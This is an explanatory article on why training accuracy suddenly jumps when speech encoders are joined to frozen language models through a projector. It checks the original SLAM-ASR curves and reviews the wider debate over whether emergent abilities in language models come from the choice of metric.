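# Sudden jumps in training accuracy when speech encoders are joined to language models

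## How a language model is trained to transcribe speech

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Since about 2023, many systems have done this with a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A text LLM can't take sound as input, so engineers attach a speech encoder, a second network that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). A small network between the two, called a projector, converts the encoder's vectors into ones the LLM can take as input.

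Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity* that such a system can work well when only the projector is trained. They also reported that its accuracy levelled off during training and then jumped, which they called "capability emergence". The design is now common. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) list 25 systems in *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding*, nearly all built from an encoder, some kind of adapter and an LLM. *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026) gives Canary-Qwen and Phi-4-Multimodal as more recent examples.

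### From recording to transcript

A two-second recording of someone saying "the ferry leaves at nine" is a list of 32,000 numbers at the usual sampling rate of 16 kHz. HuBERT, a speech encoder that learned mostly from audio without transcripts, shortens this list 320-fold to one vector every 20 milliseconds (*HuBERT*, 2021), or 100 vectors for this recording. The encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, produces vectors at the same rate. It takes 30 seconds of audio as 3,000 spectrogram frames and halves their number (*DiCoW*, 2025). Ma and colleagues pad every recording to 30 seconds when they use Whisper, so even a two-second sentence yields 1,500 vectors.

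A hundred vectors is a lot for five words, and long inputs are expensive for an LLM. The system shortens the sequence by joining neighbouring vectors end to end. Number the encoder's $T$ vectors $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_{T-1}$ and let $k$ be how many go into each group. Then

$$z_i = h_{ki} \oplus h_{ki+1} \oplus \dots \oplus h_{ki+k-1}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1, \qquad N = \lfloor T/k \rfloor,$$

where $\oplus$ means "write one vector after the other". With $k=5$, $z_0$ holds $h_0$ to $h_4$, $z_1$ holds $h_5$ to $h_9$, and the 100 vectors become 20, or 10 a second. Apart from a few leftover vectors at the end, joining throws nothing away. Each vector from the large version of HuBERT has 1,024 numbers, so each joined vector has 5,120.

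The projector then treats every joined vector separately, in two layers:

$$e_i = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For Vicuna-7B, the chat model that Ma and colleagues used most, $W_1$ maps 5,120 numbers to 2,048, and $W_2$ maps those to 4,096, the width of the LLM's input. The weights and offsets total 18,880,512 parameters. *Speech Recognition Meets Large Language Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, lists the same figure, rounded to 18.88 million. The LLM has 6.74 billion parameters and the encoder 317 million, so the projector has less than 0.3% of the combined parameters.

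An LLM receives text as vectors too, one for each token, which it looks up in a table. The 20 projected vectors join that sequence as if they were 20 more tokens. The papers describe the order as a marker that opens the user's turn, the speech vectors, an instruction such as "Transcribe speech to text.", a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and (in training only) the correct transcript. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-based Speech Recognition Through Learnable Projection* that the released code puts the speech before the user marker.

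The instruction may make little difference. On LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings, Burdisso and colleagues found that their model got 3.09% of words wrong with the original instruction and 2.84% with no text around the speech. Ma and colleagues had found the opposite with a Whisper encoder, 2.58% with the instruction and 3.19% without it. Both gaps are small, which suggests that the projector can learn the task from the training examples alone.

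### What changes during training

In this recipe the encoder and the LLM are frozen, meaning that they still take part in the computation but their parameters don't change. The training program works backwards from the LLM's errors, through its fixed layers, to find how each projector weight affected the result, and then adjusts only the projector.

Freezing saves memory and computing time, and Peng and colleagues note that developers often freeze the LLM to preserve its existing abilities with context and reasoning. Freezing the encoder can also improve accuracy. When Ma and colleagues trained the encoder along with the projector, using a 1.1-billion-parameter LLM, the word error rate on LibriSpeech's easier test set was 12.79%, compared with 4.33% when the encoder was frozen. They concluded that 1,000 hours of speech is too little to retrain an encoder for one particular LLM. When they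 removed the encoder and gave the projector plain acoustic features, the error rate was 68.95%. Not all developers freeze the encoder, though. Peng and colleagues cite FireRedASR, whose developers trained the encoder and adapter together with small additions to the LLM, and got leading results.

In each training step, the program runs a batch of recordings through the system, measures the errors and updates the projector once. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) trained with 8 recordings on each of two processors, or 16 per step, so their 50,000 steps covered 800,000 recordings, about three epochs of LibriSpeech. Ma and colleagues give a batch size of 6 and an epoch of around 12,000 steps. Those figures are consistent if 6 is the number on each of their four processors, which makes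 24 recordings per step. Step 5,000 may therefore represent different amounts of speech on different groups' charts. The runs are short in hours. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *SLAM-LLM*, a paper on their software toolkit, that one epoch on 1,000 hours of speech takes about four hours on four A100 processors.

The learning rate sets how large each update is. A projector starts with random weights, so the first corrections are a poor guide to what its weights should be, and large early updates can do lasting damage. The usual precaution is warm-up, which raises the learning rate from near zero to its maximum over the first steps. Ma and colleagues warmed up for 1,000 steps and then held the rate at 0.0001, so a change in the learning rate cannot explain a bend in one of their curves after step 1,000.

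The LLM's input also differs between training and use. In training, the input includes the correct transcript. When the LLM predicts the word after "the ferry", its input is the speech, the instruction and the words "the ferry", even if it predicted "train" instead of "ferry" one position earlier. This method, called teacher forcing, lets the LLM compute its predictions for every position at once, with a mask that stops each position from drawing on later ones. In use there is no transcript, so the LLM adds its own output to the input one token at a time, and a wrong word stays in the input and influences everything after it. Ma and colleagues reduce this problem with beam search, which keeps the four most probable partial transcripts and chooses among them at the end.

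### Accuracy, loss and word error rate

Let the correct transcript consist of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, and let $p(v \mid y_{<j}, S, P)$ be the probability that the LLM gives to token $v$ at position $j$, given the correct earlier tokens $y_{<j}$, the speech $S$ and the instruction $P$. Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which the most probable token is the right one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v\, p(v \mid y_{<j}, S, P) = y_j\right].$$

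The bracket counts 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The loss, which training reduces, uses the probability of the correct token instead:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \ln p(y_j \mid y_{<j}, S, P).$$

Both cover the transcript only. The speech vectors and the instruction are input, and nothing scores the LLM on predicting them.

Here are invented numbers for the ferry sentence, with one token per word and the end-of-transcript marker left out.

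| Correct earlier words | Correct token | LLM's top guess | Probability of correct token | −ln of that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | the | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | ferry | train | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the ferry | leaves | leaves | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| the ferry leaves | at | at | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| the ferry leaves at | nine | noon | 0.20 | 1.61 |

Three of the five top guesses are right, so the accuracy is 60%. The loss is the average of the last column, 5.74 / 5 = 1.15. Either can change without the other. If the probability of "ferry" rose from 0.10 to 0.30 while "train" stayed ahead at 0.35, the loss would fall to 0.93 and the accuracy would still be 60%.

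Word error rate (WER) applies to the transcript that the system writes by itself:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{number of words spoken}},$$

counting the smallest set of changes that accounts for the difference. Without teacher forcing, the LLM in the example writes "the train", and "train" now belongs to its input. Say it continues "is late" and stops. Set against "the ferry leaves at nine", the result has three substitutions and one deletion, a WER of 4/5, or 80%. So the same model on the same recording can have 60% next-token accuracy and still get four words in five wrong. WER can also go above 100%, since a system may insert any number of extra words.

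### Attention, LoRA and CTC

Attention is the mechanism by which an LLM combines information from different positions. In each attention layer, every position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. Position $i$ gives each position $j$ up to and including itself the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

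where $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. This is how the sound of "ferry" can reach the prediction of "ferry". Nothing in the design guarantees that it will, because the weight can fall on the preceding words instead. What the LLM can predict from those words alone is its text prior, and a next-token accuracy of 40%, say, might come entirely from there. The system has grounding once its predictions depend on what the speaker said.

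Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to change an LLM's behaviour without altering its original weights. Next to a frozen matrix $W$ the developer adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

and trains only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is the narrow dimension of both, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, whereas a rank-32 adapter for it has 262,144. Ma and colleagues put adapters of that rank on four matrices in every attention layer of Vicuna-7B, for a lip-reading system, which added 33.6 million parameters. LoRA is not always so small: Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Phonemes vs. Projectors*, used rank 512 and had about half a billion trainable parameters for an LLM of 1.7 billion. It often helps with transcription. Moumen and colleagues reduced WER on LibriSpeech's easier test set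 from 2.01% to 1.70% by adding it to a 7-billion-parameter LLM.

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss for training a speech encoder to output text directly. The difficulty it addresses is that a transcript gives the letters but not their timing. At each frame the encoder gives a probability to every letter and to a "blank". A path is one choice per frame, and a fixed rule turns a path into text by merging repeats and then deleting blanks. With three frames and "–" for the blank, five paths give the word "at": aat, att, at–, a–t and –at. CTC adds up the probabilities of all such paths,

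$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \,\to\, y}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\pi_t \mid x),$$

and the loss is $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the recording and $\pi$ runs over the paths that reduce to the transcript $y$. No earlier words of the correct transcript enter the formula, so CTC offers no teacher-forced text from which to guess the next word. Developers often use it to prepare an encoder before joining it to an LLM. HuBERT's makers fine-tuned their encoder for recognition this way, and when Ma and colleagues switched from the plain large HuBERT to a version fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, WER fell from 4.53% to 2.10%.

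### Two meanings of "emergence"

Ma and colleagues used "capability emergence" to mean emergence over training, in which a model abruptly gains an ability during a single training run. The horizontal axis of their charts is the training step.

Much of the literature on LLMs uses "emergence" to describe a difference between finished models of several sizes. Researchers give them all the same test and find that the small ones fail and the large ones succeed. This emergence with scale is easy to confuse with a sudden jump during training, partly because a longer run also uses more data and computation, and "scale" can refer to either of those as well as to size. But neither implies the other, since a small model may pick up an ability suddenly and a large model may gradually acquire one that smaller models never reach.

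## The training curves in which the jump was first reported

Ma and colleagues reported the jump in a short section at the end of their 2024 paper. Most of the paper compares the final word error rates of different encoders and LLMs, and the charts follow some of those systems through training. Ma and colleagues trained all of them on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, without data augmentation (adding altered copies of recordings to make the training set more varied). In every run on the charts except one, they trained only the projector. They used the AdamW optimiser without weight decay, which many developers add to pull the weights steadily towards zero. Each run could last up to 100,000 steps, but they stopped it early if the loss on a separate validation set stopped falling.

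### A fast rise, a slow rise and a "spike"

The charts plot next-token accuracy on the training data against the training step. Ma and colleagues write that accuracy climbs quickly at first, then slowly, and then "spikes", as if "the ability is suddenly learned". They write that this happens within one epoch, which they put at around 12,000 steps. They give no rule for what counts as a spike or which step it falls on, so "earlier" and "later" are judgements made by eye.

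Memorisation of training examples, which can make training accuracy misleading, is less of a worry here than usual. Training code normally records the accuracy on a batch from the same pass that produces the loss, before it updates the projector on that batch. During the first epoch every batch is new to the projector, so the curve is close to a test on unseen recordings, although they come from the same collection of audiobooks. Memorised recordings therefore can't explain a jump in the first epoch, though they could explain a later one.

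### How much speech a step covers

The figure of 12,000 steps is possible to check. The training part of LibriSpeech contains 281,241 recordings, the sum of the three portions listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*. The batch size of 6 was only for encoders other than Whisper, and the Whisper runs used 4. The instructions for their released code, GitHub's *ASR_Librispeech*, include an example with 4 recordings per processor and no gradient accumulation (adding up the corrections from several batches before making one update). If both batch sizes are per processor, the numbers are:

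| | Whisper encoders | Other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings per processor | 4 | 6 |
| Recordings per step on four processors | 16 | 24 |
| Steps in one epoch | 17,578 | 11,718 |
| Share of the training set covered in 12,000 steps | 68% | 102% |

If the batch sizes were totals for all four processors, an epoch would take 70,310 or 46,874 steps, far more than the stated 12,000. With per-processor batch sizes, the stated length fits HuBERT and WavLM but is about a third too short for Whisper, which two of the paper's three comparisons use throughout.

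In *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR*, Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues (2024) later set out to follow Ma and colleagues' original recipe, SLAM-ASR, but trained projectors for WavLM with a batch size of 4 rather than the 6 given in the original paper. They published no training curves, so their work can't confirm or contradict the jump.

### Better encoders and earlier jumps

The first comparison keeps Vicuna-7B as the LLM and varies the speech encoder. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy jumped earlier with the better-performing encoders, Whisper Large and WavLM Large. Their explanation is that the task is "essentially to align speech representations with LLMs", and that a powerful encoder produces vectors that are easier for the projector to align.

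Final error rates varied widely with the encoder. With WavLM Large, the system got 2.37% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's easier test set and 4.90% on the harder one. With Whisper Large, it got 2.58% and 6.47% wrong, and with Whisper-tiny, 7.07% and 16.01%. The two strong encoders were trained very differently, Whisper on transcribed speech and WavLM on 94,000 hours of audio without transcripts. Accuracy jumped early with both, so the cause is probably not specific to one encoder's training.

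But the runs being compared differ in several ways. Each step covers 24 recordings in a WavLM run and 16 in a Whisper run, so at any given step the WavLM projector has been trained on 50% more recordings. WavLM Large would therefore jump at an earlier step than a small Whisper model even if both needed the same amount of speech. Batch size doesn't explain why Whisper Large jumped before weaker encoders, because it got no more data per step than any of them.

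The encoders also differ in how much silence they pass on. LibriSpeech's training recordings average 12.3 seconds, which gives the LLM about 123 speech vectors. Whisper pads its input to 30 seconds, so the LLM receives 300 vectors, of which an average of 177 cover only padding. The projector may have to learn to make these harmless, which WavLM's projector doesn't have to do to the same extent.

The smaller encoders also output shorter vectors, so their projectors have fewer parameters (12.33 million for Whisper-tiny and 21.50 million for Whisper Large). A larger projector could conceivably learn faster, but in the comparison between LLMs, the runs with larger projectors jumped later, which counts against this as a general explanation.

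Ma and colleagues built a pair of systems that avoids nearly all of these problems. HuBERT Large and the version of it fine-tuned on LibriSpeech have the same size, vector width and batch size, and neither needs padding to 30 seconds. Fine-tuning roughly halved the error rate. It would be much better evidence that the quality of the vectors matters if the fine-tuned version also jumped well before the plain one. In their written results, Ma and colleagues describe only Whisper Large and WavLM Large as jumping early.

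### Smaller LLMs and earlier jumps

In the second comparison, Ma and colleagues kept Whisper Large and changed the LLM. Training accuracy jumped earlier with the two smaller LLMs, but the finished systems that used them made more errors.

| LLM | Parameters | Width of input vectors | Projector parameters | WER, easier / harder test set | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA-Chat | 1.10 billion | 2,048 | 17.31 million | 4.33% / 8.62% | earlier |
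| Phi-2 | 2.78 billion | 2,560 | 18.35 million | 3.88% / 7.19% | earlier |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 6.74 billion | 4,096 | 21.50 million | 2.72% / 6.79% | later |
| Vicuna | 6.74 billion | 4,096 | 21.50 million | 2.58% / 6.47% | later |

Ma and colleagues concluded that larger language models are harder to align with speech features than smaller ones. Comparing runs by training step is fairer here than in the encoder comparison, since every run has the same encoder, the same padding and, by their description, the same batch size. The result also goes against any simple link between this jump and emergence with scale, because the small LLMs gained the ability too, and sooner.

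It is less clear that size is responsible. There are only three sizes, and the two LLMs at the largest size are both built on Meta's LLaMA models, while Phi-2 comes from Microsoft. LLMs from different families may also split text into different tokens, so an accuracy of 50% may not mean quite the same thing for each. Width grows with size in the table, so the difficulty may come from width rather than size. Comparing several sizes from one family would remove some of these differences, though width would usually still grow with size.

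The learning rate could also matter. Gaido, Papi and colleagues note in *The Warmup Dilemma*, a study of learning-rate schedules in speech-to-text training, that developers often lower it for larger models. Ma and colleagues give a single maximum of 0.0001 for all their runs. The projector they trained was roughly the same size each time, but the corrections reached it through a different LLM, and one rate may not suit all four equally well. A badly chosen rate could delay a jump even if the LLM is not inherently harder to align.

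It is also unclear which small model they used. The paper treats TinyLLaMA as a raw pretrained model and TinyLLaMA-Chat as its chat version, but the download links are reversed. The TinyLLaMA link leads to a chat model, and the TinyLLaMA-Chat link leads to a checkpoint from pretraining. The published version of the paper has the same links. The mistake may be only in the footnotes, and with Whisper Large the two models had almost the same error rate on the easier test set, 4.39% and 4.33%. But if the labels are wrong, the chart compares a raw 1-billion-parameter model with 7-billion-parameter chat models, and the difference between raw and chat models could also explain the timing.

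### Freezing or training the encoder

The third comparison is the most dramatic and the only one with accuracy and step numbers for individual runs. Ma and colleagues joined Whisper Large to TinyLLaMA-Chat and either froze the encoder or trained it along with the projector. Both runs rose quickly to around 40% accuracy. The model with the frozen encoder "completes the cross-modal alignment" in 1,000 steps, while the one with the trainable encoder takes until step 25,000.

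At 16 recordings per step, the frozen run jumped after about 16,000 recordings, or 55 hours of speech. The other run jumped after about 400,000, or 1.4 passes through the training set. The claim that the jump happens within one epoch therefore does not apply to this second run, and memorised recordings could have contributed to its jump.

Both runs used the same LLM and the same transcripts, so the shared level of 40% may simply reflect how well TinyLLaMA-Chat predicts the text without using the speech. Ma and colleagues did not measure this, but they did measure the perplexity of three larger LLMs on the test transcripts alone (perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better). LLaMA-2 predicted the text better than Vicuna, with a perplexity of 53.74 against 76.44 on the easier test set, but it was worse at transcription, with 3.01% of words wrong against 2.58%.

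The run with the trainable encoder also ended badly, with 22.83% of words wrong on the harder test set, against 8.62% for the frozen one. Some of Ma and colleagues' other results fit their view that the trainable run had too little data. The developers of Qwen-Audio, a model for speech and other sounds, trained a Whisper Large encoder through a frozen LLM with more than 30,000 hours of audio. When Ma and colleagues connected that encoder to Vicuna and froze it, the error rate was 2.52%, slightly better than with the original Whisper Large, so training an encoder through a frozen LLM doesn't have to ruin it.

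Another possible cause is the learning rate. A rate of 0.0001 is reasonable for a projector that starts from random weights, but it may be far too high for an encoder that already works. One script on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, fine-tunes all of Whisper Large on the same 960 hours with a maximum rate of 0.000003, about 33 times lower. If Ma and colleagues also used 0.0001 for the encoder, as their description implies, the early updates could have damaged its vectors, and the model would have had to relearn them before it could transcribe. The run also had about 38 times as many parameters to train, 652 million instead of 17 million. Without a second run at a lower encoder rate, we can't tell whether the cause was too little data or updates that were too large.

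The same group later trained part of an encoder on much less speech. In their 2026 paper on the SLAM-LLM toolkit, Ma and colleagues trained systems for Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian on 200 hours of speech per language. They froze the first 30 layers of a Whisper encoder, trained the last two, and added LoRA to the LLM. The Thai system got 16.13% of words wrong, compared with 17.08% for a complete Whisper model fine-tuned on the same amount of data. They don't report a version with the encoder fully frozen, so we can't tell whether training those two layers helped, but it evidently did no great harm.

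### The jump at the end of warm-up

The frozen run jumped at about step 1,000, which is also when warm-up ends. If the learning rate rises in a straight line, the first 1,000 updates are equivalent to only 500 updates at the full rate, and the first 500 come before the rate reaches 0.00005. Accuracy might therefore jump partly because the updates have become large enough to make a difference. Gaido and colleagues give some reason to take this seriously, as they describe how the developers of OWSM, a family of speech recognisers, resorted to a two-stage warm-up to get large models to train properly. However, those developers were training whole speech models, which is harder than training a projector.

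Changing the length of the warm-up would show whether the schedule determines when the jump happens. If the warm-up lasted 3,000 steps and the jump moved to about step 3,000, it would. Ma and colleagues report no such run.

Learning-rate warm-up can't fully explain the jumps. The 7-billion-parameter LLMs jumped later than TinyLLaMA-Chat, when the learning rate was probably already constant. The run with the trainable encoder jumped 24,000 steps after warm-up ended, when the rate was certainly constant.

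### What "alignment" could mean

Ma and colleagues explain all three comparisons by how hard it is to align speech with the LLM, but their only measure of alignment is the accuracy curve itself. Saying that a larger LLM is harder to align therefore adds little to the observation that its jump came later.

One natural reading is that the projector learns to turn the sound of each word into something like the LLM's own vector for that word. Kumar and colleagues looked for this in finished systems by training a projector on recorded contact-centre calls and matching each projected speech vector to the nearest token in the LLM's vocabulary. In the example they print, a caller reads out a phone number, and the nearest tokens are mostly gibberish in mixed scripts, with fragments of code. When they also trained the LLM with LoRA, the nearest tokens included recognisable pieces of "yes", "that",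 "three" and "five".

The system with the gibberish tokens still transcribed the calls with a word error rate of 13.8%, against 11.6% with LoRA. So a frozen LLM can use speech vectors well even when they look nothing like the words it should write, and the jump need not involve a sudden match between speech vectors and word vectors. However, this evidence comes from a few printed examples at the end of training, and nobody in these papers compared the vectors before and after a jump.

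Kumar and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with the phrase "the ability is suddenly learned". They tested the public LibriSpeech-trained system on other kinds of English speech. Its word error rate was 2.6% on LibriSpeech, 51.5% on recordings made by volunteers and more than 100% on telephone conversations. The same WavLM encoder, trained with CTC and no LLM, also had a 2.6% error rate on LibriSpeech, but only 26.2% on the volunteer recordings and 38.5% on the telephone conversations. Whether or not the projector learns suddenly, it seems to learn to transcribe only recordings much like the ones it trained on.

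### Repeated runs and other curves

Ma and colleagues show one curve for each combination of encoder and LLM. They report no repeats with different random seeds, which set the projector's starting weights and the order of the recordings. If a new seed could shift a jump by several thousand steps, some of the orderings above might be due to chance. The gap between 1,000 and 25,000 steps looks too wide to explain this way, but they give no step numbers for the encoder comparison.

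Reports of what should be the same system give different final error rates. For WavLM Large with Vicuna-7B, the 2024 paper gives 2.37% on the easier test set, the GitHub page 2.28%, and the published version of the paper 2.13%. Kumar and colleagues measured 2.6% with the publicly released projector. Different checkpoints or settings may be responsible. The final error rate doesn't measure when the jump happens, but the variation is a reason not to give much weight to small differences between single runs in this setup.

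The paper has no loss curves either, so it can't show whether the loss fell as abruptly as the accuracy rose or whether the choice of measure exaggerated the jump. It also has no curves for held-out recordings, though Ma and colleagues must have calculated the validation loss repeatedly, since they used it to decide when to stop. The run with the trainable encoder was still going at step 25,000, so unless they waived the stopping rule, its validation loss was probably still falling slowly while its accuracy stayed low. The rule could also hide late jumps, because a run that seemed to have stalled would end before its accuracy could jump.

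### The AAAI version and the toolkit paper

The version Ma and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2025 keeps the term "capability emergence", the statement about one epoch of around 12,000 steps, and the charts for different encoders and LLMs. It no longer describes the fast rise, the slow rise and the spike. The main text also omits the comparison between frozen and trainable encoders, including its error rates, and refers readers to supplementary materials for "more explorations". Ma and colleagues added that an earlier jump would make training cheaper, and left this for future work.

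The new version has results on a second dataset, GigaSpeech, which is noisier and more varied than LibriSpeech. The best system got 11.1% of words wrong on its test set after training on 1,000 hours. There are no accuracy curves for GigaSpeech, so the published evidence for the jump still comes only from audiobooks and from a single type of projector. Ma and colleagues mention that a Q-Former, a projector that uses attention to condense the speech vectors, trained less stably and less efficiently in preliminary experiments, but they don't show its curves.

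Several error rates changed between the two versions, which affects the claim that better encoders jump earlier. All the Whisper results stayed the same, but HuBERT Base went from 5.39% to 4.43% on the easier test set, which moved it ahead of Whisper-base (5.07%). Ma and colleagues don't explain the revisions or say whether they redrew the curves from new runs. The quality ranking of the weaker encoders is therefore uncertain, and so is any relationship between quality and timing beyond the two best encoders jumping first.

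The 2026 toolkit paper repeats most of the error rates but has no training curves and doesn't claim emergence, even in its list of lessons from the speech experiments. The omission isn't a retraction, since the paper is a guide to training recipes for speech, sound and music and refers readers to the 2024 paper for details of the speech recognition work.

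## The dispute over whether sudden abilities in language models come from the choice of measure

Ma and colleagues plotted only accuracy, so their curves can't show whether the model itself changed suddenly or only its score did. Researchers had already argued about this for text-only language models, usually using curves plotted against model size rather than training step. They often treat three questions as one: whether a curve stays abrupt under every reasonable measure, whether the model's internal workings change abruptly, and whether anyone could have predicted the change. The answers can differ, just as water boils abruptly but at a predictable temperature.

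### Abilities that small models lacked

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities emerge as models are scaled up. They collected published test results and plotted them against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. Typically, scores stay near chance over a wide range of compute and then rise well above chance. On a test of short sums and multiplications, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

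Such a pattern makes small models a poor guide to large ones. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

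Wei and colleagues thought better data might lower the thresholds. They also saw that the measure could be part of the problem, because a score that requires a long answer to match exactly can hide gradual improvement. For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, they calculated the loss on the correct answers. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They still thought the measure didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

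### Scores that require every token to be right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that caveat into a general explanation. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens, the model gets each of them right with probability $p$, and errors at different positions are independent. Then

$$P(\text{whole answer right}) = p^L, \qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} = L(1-p).$$

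For an answer of 30 tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.000000001 | 15 |
| 0.80 | 0.001 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.3 |

Each extra percentage point of $p$ removes 0.3 wrong tokens, whether the model is weak or strong. The all-or-nothing score has a slope of $Lp^{L-1}$, which is nearly zero at $p=0.5$ and about 22 at $p=0.99$. On that score, an improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore looks like almost no learning, while the much smaller step from 0.95 to 0.99 looks like a new ability.

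Small test sets make this worse. At $p=0.8$ a model gets about one answer in 800 completely right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions, the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

To connect $p$ with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power law, $(c/N)^\beta$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $c$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Since $p$ is the exponential of minus the loss, the score for $L$ tokens is

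$$s_L(N) = \exp\!\left[-L\left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right] = s_1\!\left(\frac{N}{L^{1/\beta}}\right).$$

The right-hand side means that a long answer has the same curve as a one-token answer, but at model sizes $L^{1/\beta}$ times larger. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $L = 30$, that factor is 900. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a delay of the same form for answers made up of several fields that must all be correct. Most such charts plot size on a logarithmic axis, so a longer answer moves the climb to the right without making it steeper. How sudden the climb looks depends partly on which sizes developers have trained. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were available for testing in 2023, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

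Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent. If 95% of answers were entirely right and the other 5% entirely wrong, $p$ and the exact-match score would both be 0.95, whereas independent errors would give an exact-match score of 0.21.

Multiple-choice tests need a different argument, since there is only one answer to get right. A model gets a question right once it gives the correct option the highest probability, even if that probability rises only from 0.24 to 0.26. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as a continuous score passing a threshold, and *Finite Certificates* proves that the result can jump however small the steps in the score are. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so the average rises gradually unless many of them cross their thresholds at around the same model size.

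### Old results under new measures

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by asking the four GPT-3 models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, and performance improved steadily with size. Because only the scoring changed, this is good evidence for their explanation in the case of arithmetic. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as $p^L$ predicts.

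"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had less data for other models. In a list of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, more than 92% appeared under one of two measures, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. This would be weaker evidence that the choice of measure causes the jumps if most tasks used those two measures anyway, but BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, the paper replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities given to the options, and the jumps disappeared.

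Researchers also created jumps on purpose by changing the measure. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with error below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. The choice of measure can therefore produce a jump by itself, though this doesn't prove that it did in every published case.

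The paper describes some earlier claims as mirages but explicitly leaves open that language models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was blunter in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

The two sides partly agree, since Wei and colleagues had also found that loss improved before accuracy did. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the ability. The exact-match score is the natural measure for someone who needs a correct sum, because an answer with four of its five digits right is of little use to them. But the score gives little information about how the model came to produce correct sums, which an explanation of the jump needs.

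### Errors that add up over several steps

Errors can compound across reasoning steps as they do across tokens. Son, Ko and Choi (*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they wrote to require five to seven steps, such as working out a person's zodiac sign from clues about age, schooling and polite forms of speech. Most models scored near zero, but scores rose sharply above a certain amount of training compute.

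For each step, Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the weaker models' results and used it to predict how the five strongest would do. The predictions held for every step except the last. In the zodiac questions the last step is a simple division, which hardly seems to require a new ability, so they suggest that errors had accumulated. A model that gets each of seven steps right 60% of the time reaches the correct answer in 3% of cases, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time reaches it in 48%.

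This gives the artefact explanation only moderate support. Accumulated errors should bend the curve a little more at each step, so it is odd that a straight line stops fitting only at the end. There are just 50 questions of each kind, and Son and colleagues present accumulation as a hypothesis. Their threshold of $2\times10^{25}$ operations also looks too high. By their formula (six times parameters times training tokens), the 14-billion-parameter model they place just above it would have needed about 240 trillion tokens of text.

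### A threshold that other measures did not remove

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. For the three main runs, they also tested checkpoints saved about every 43 billion tokens, so their results cover emergence during training as well as with scale. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

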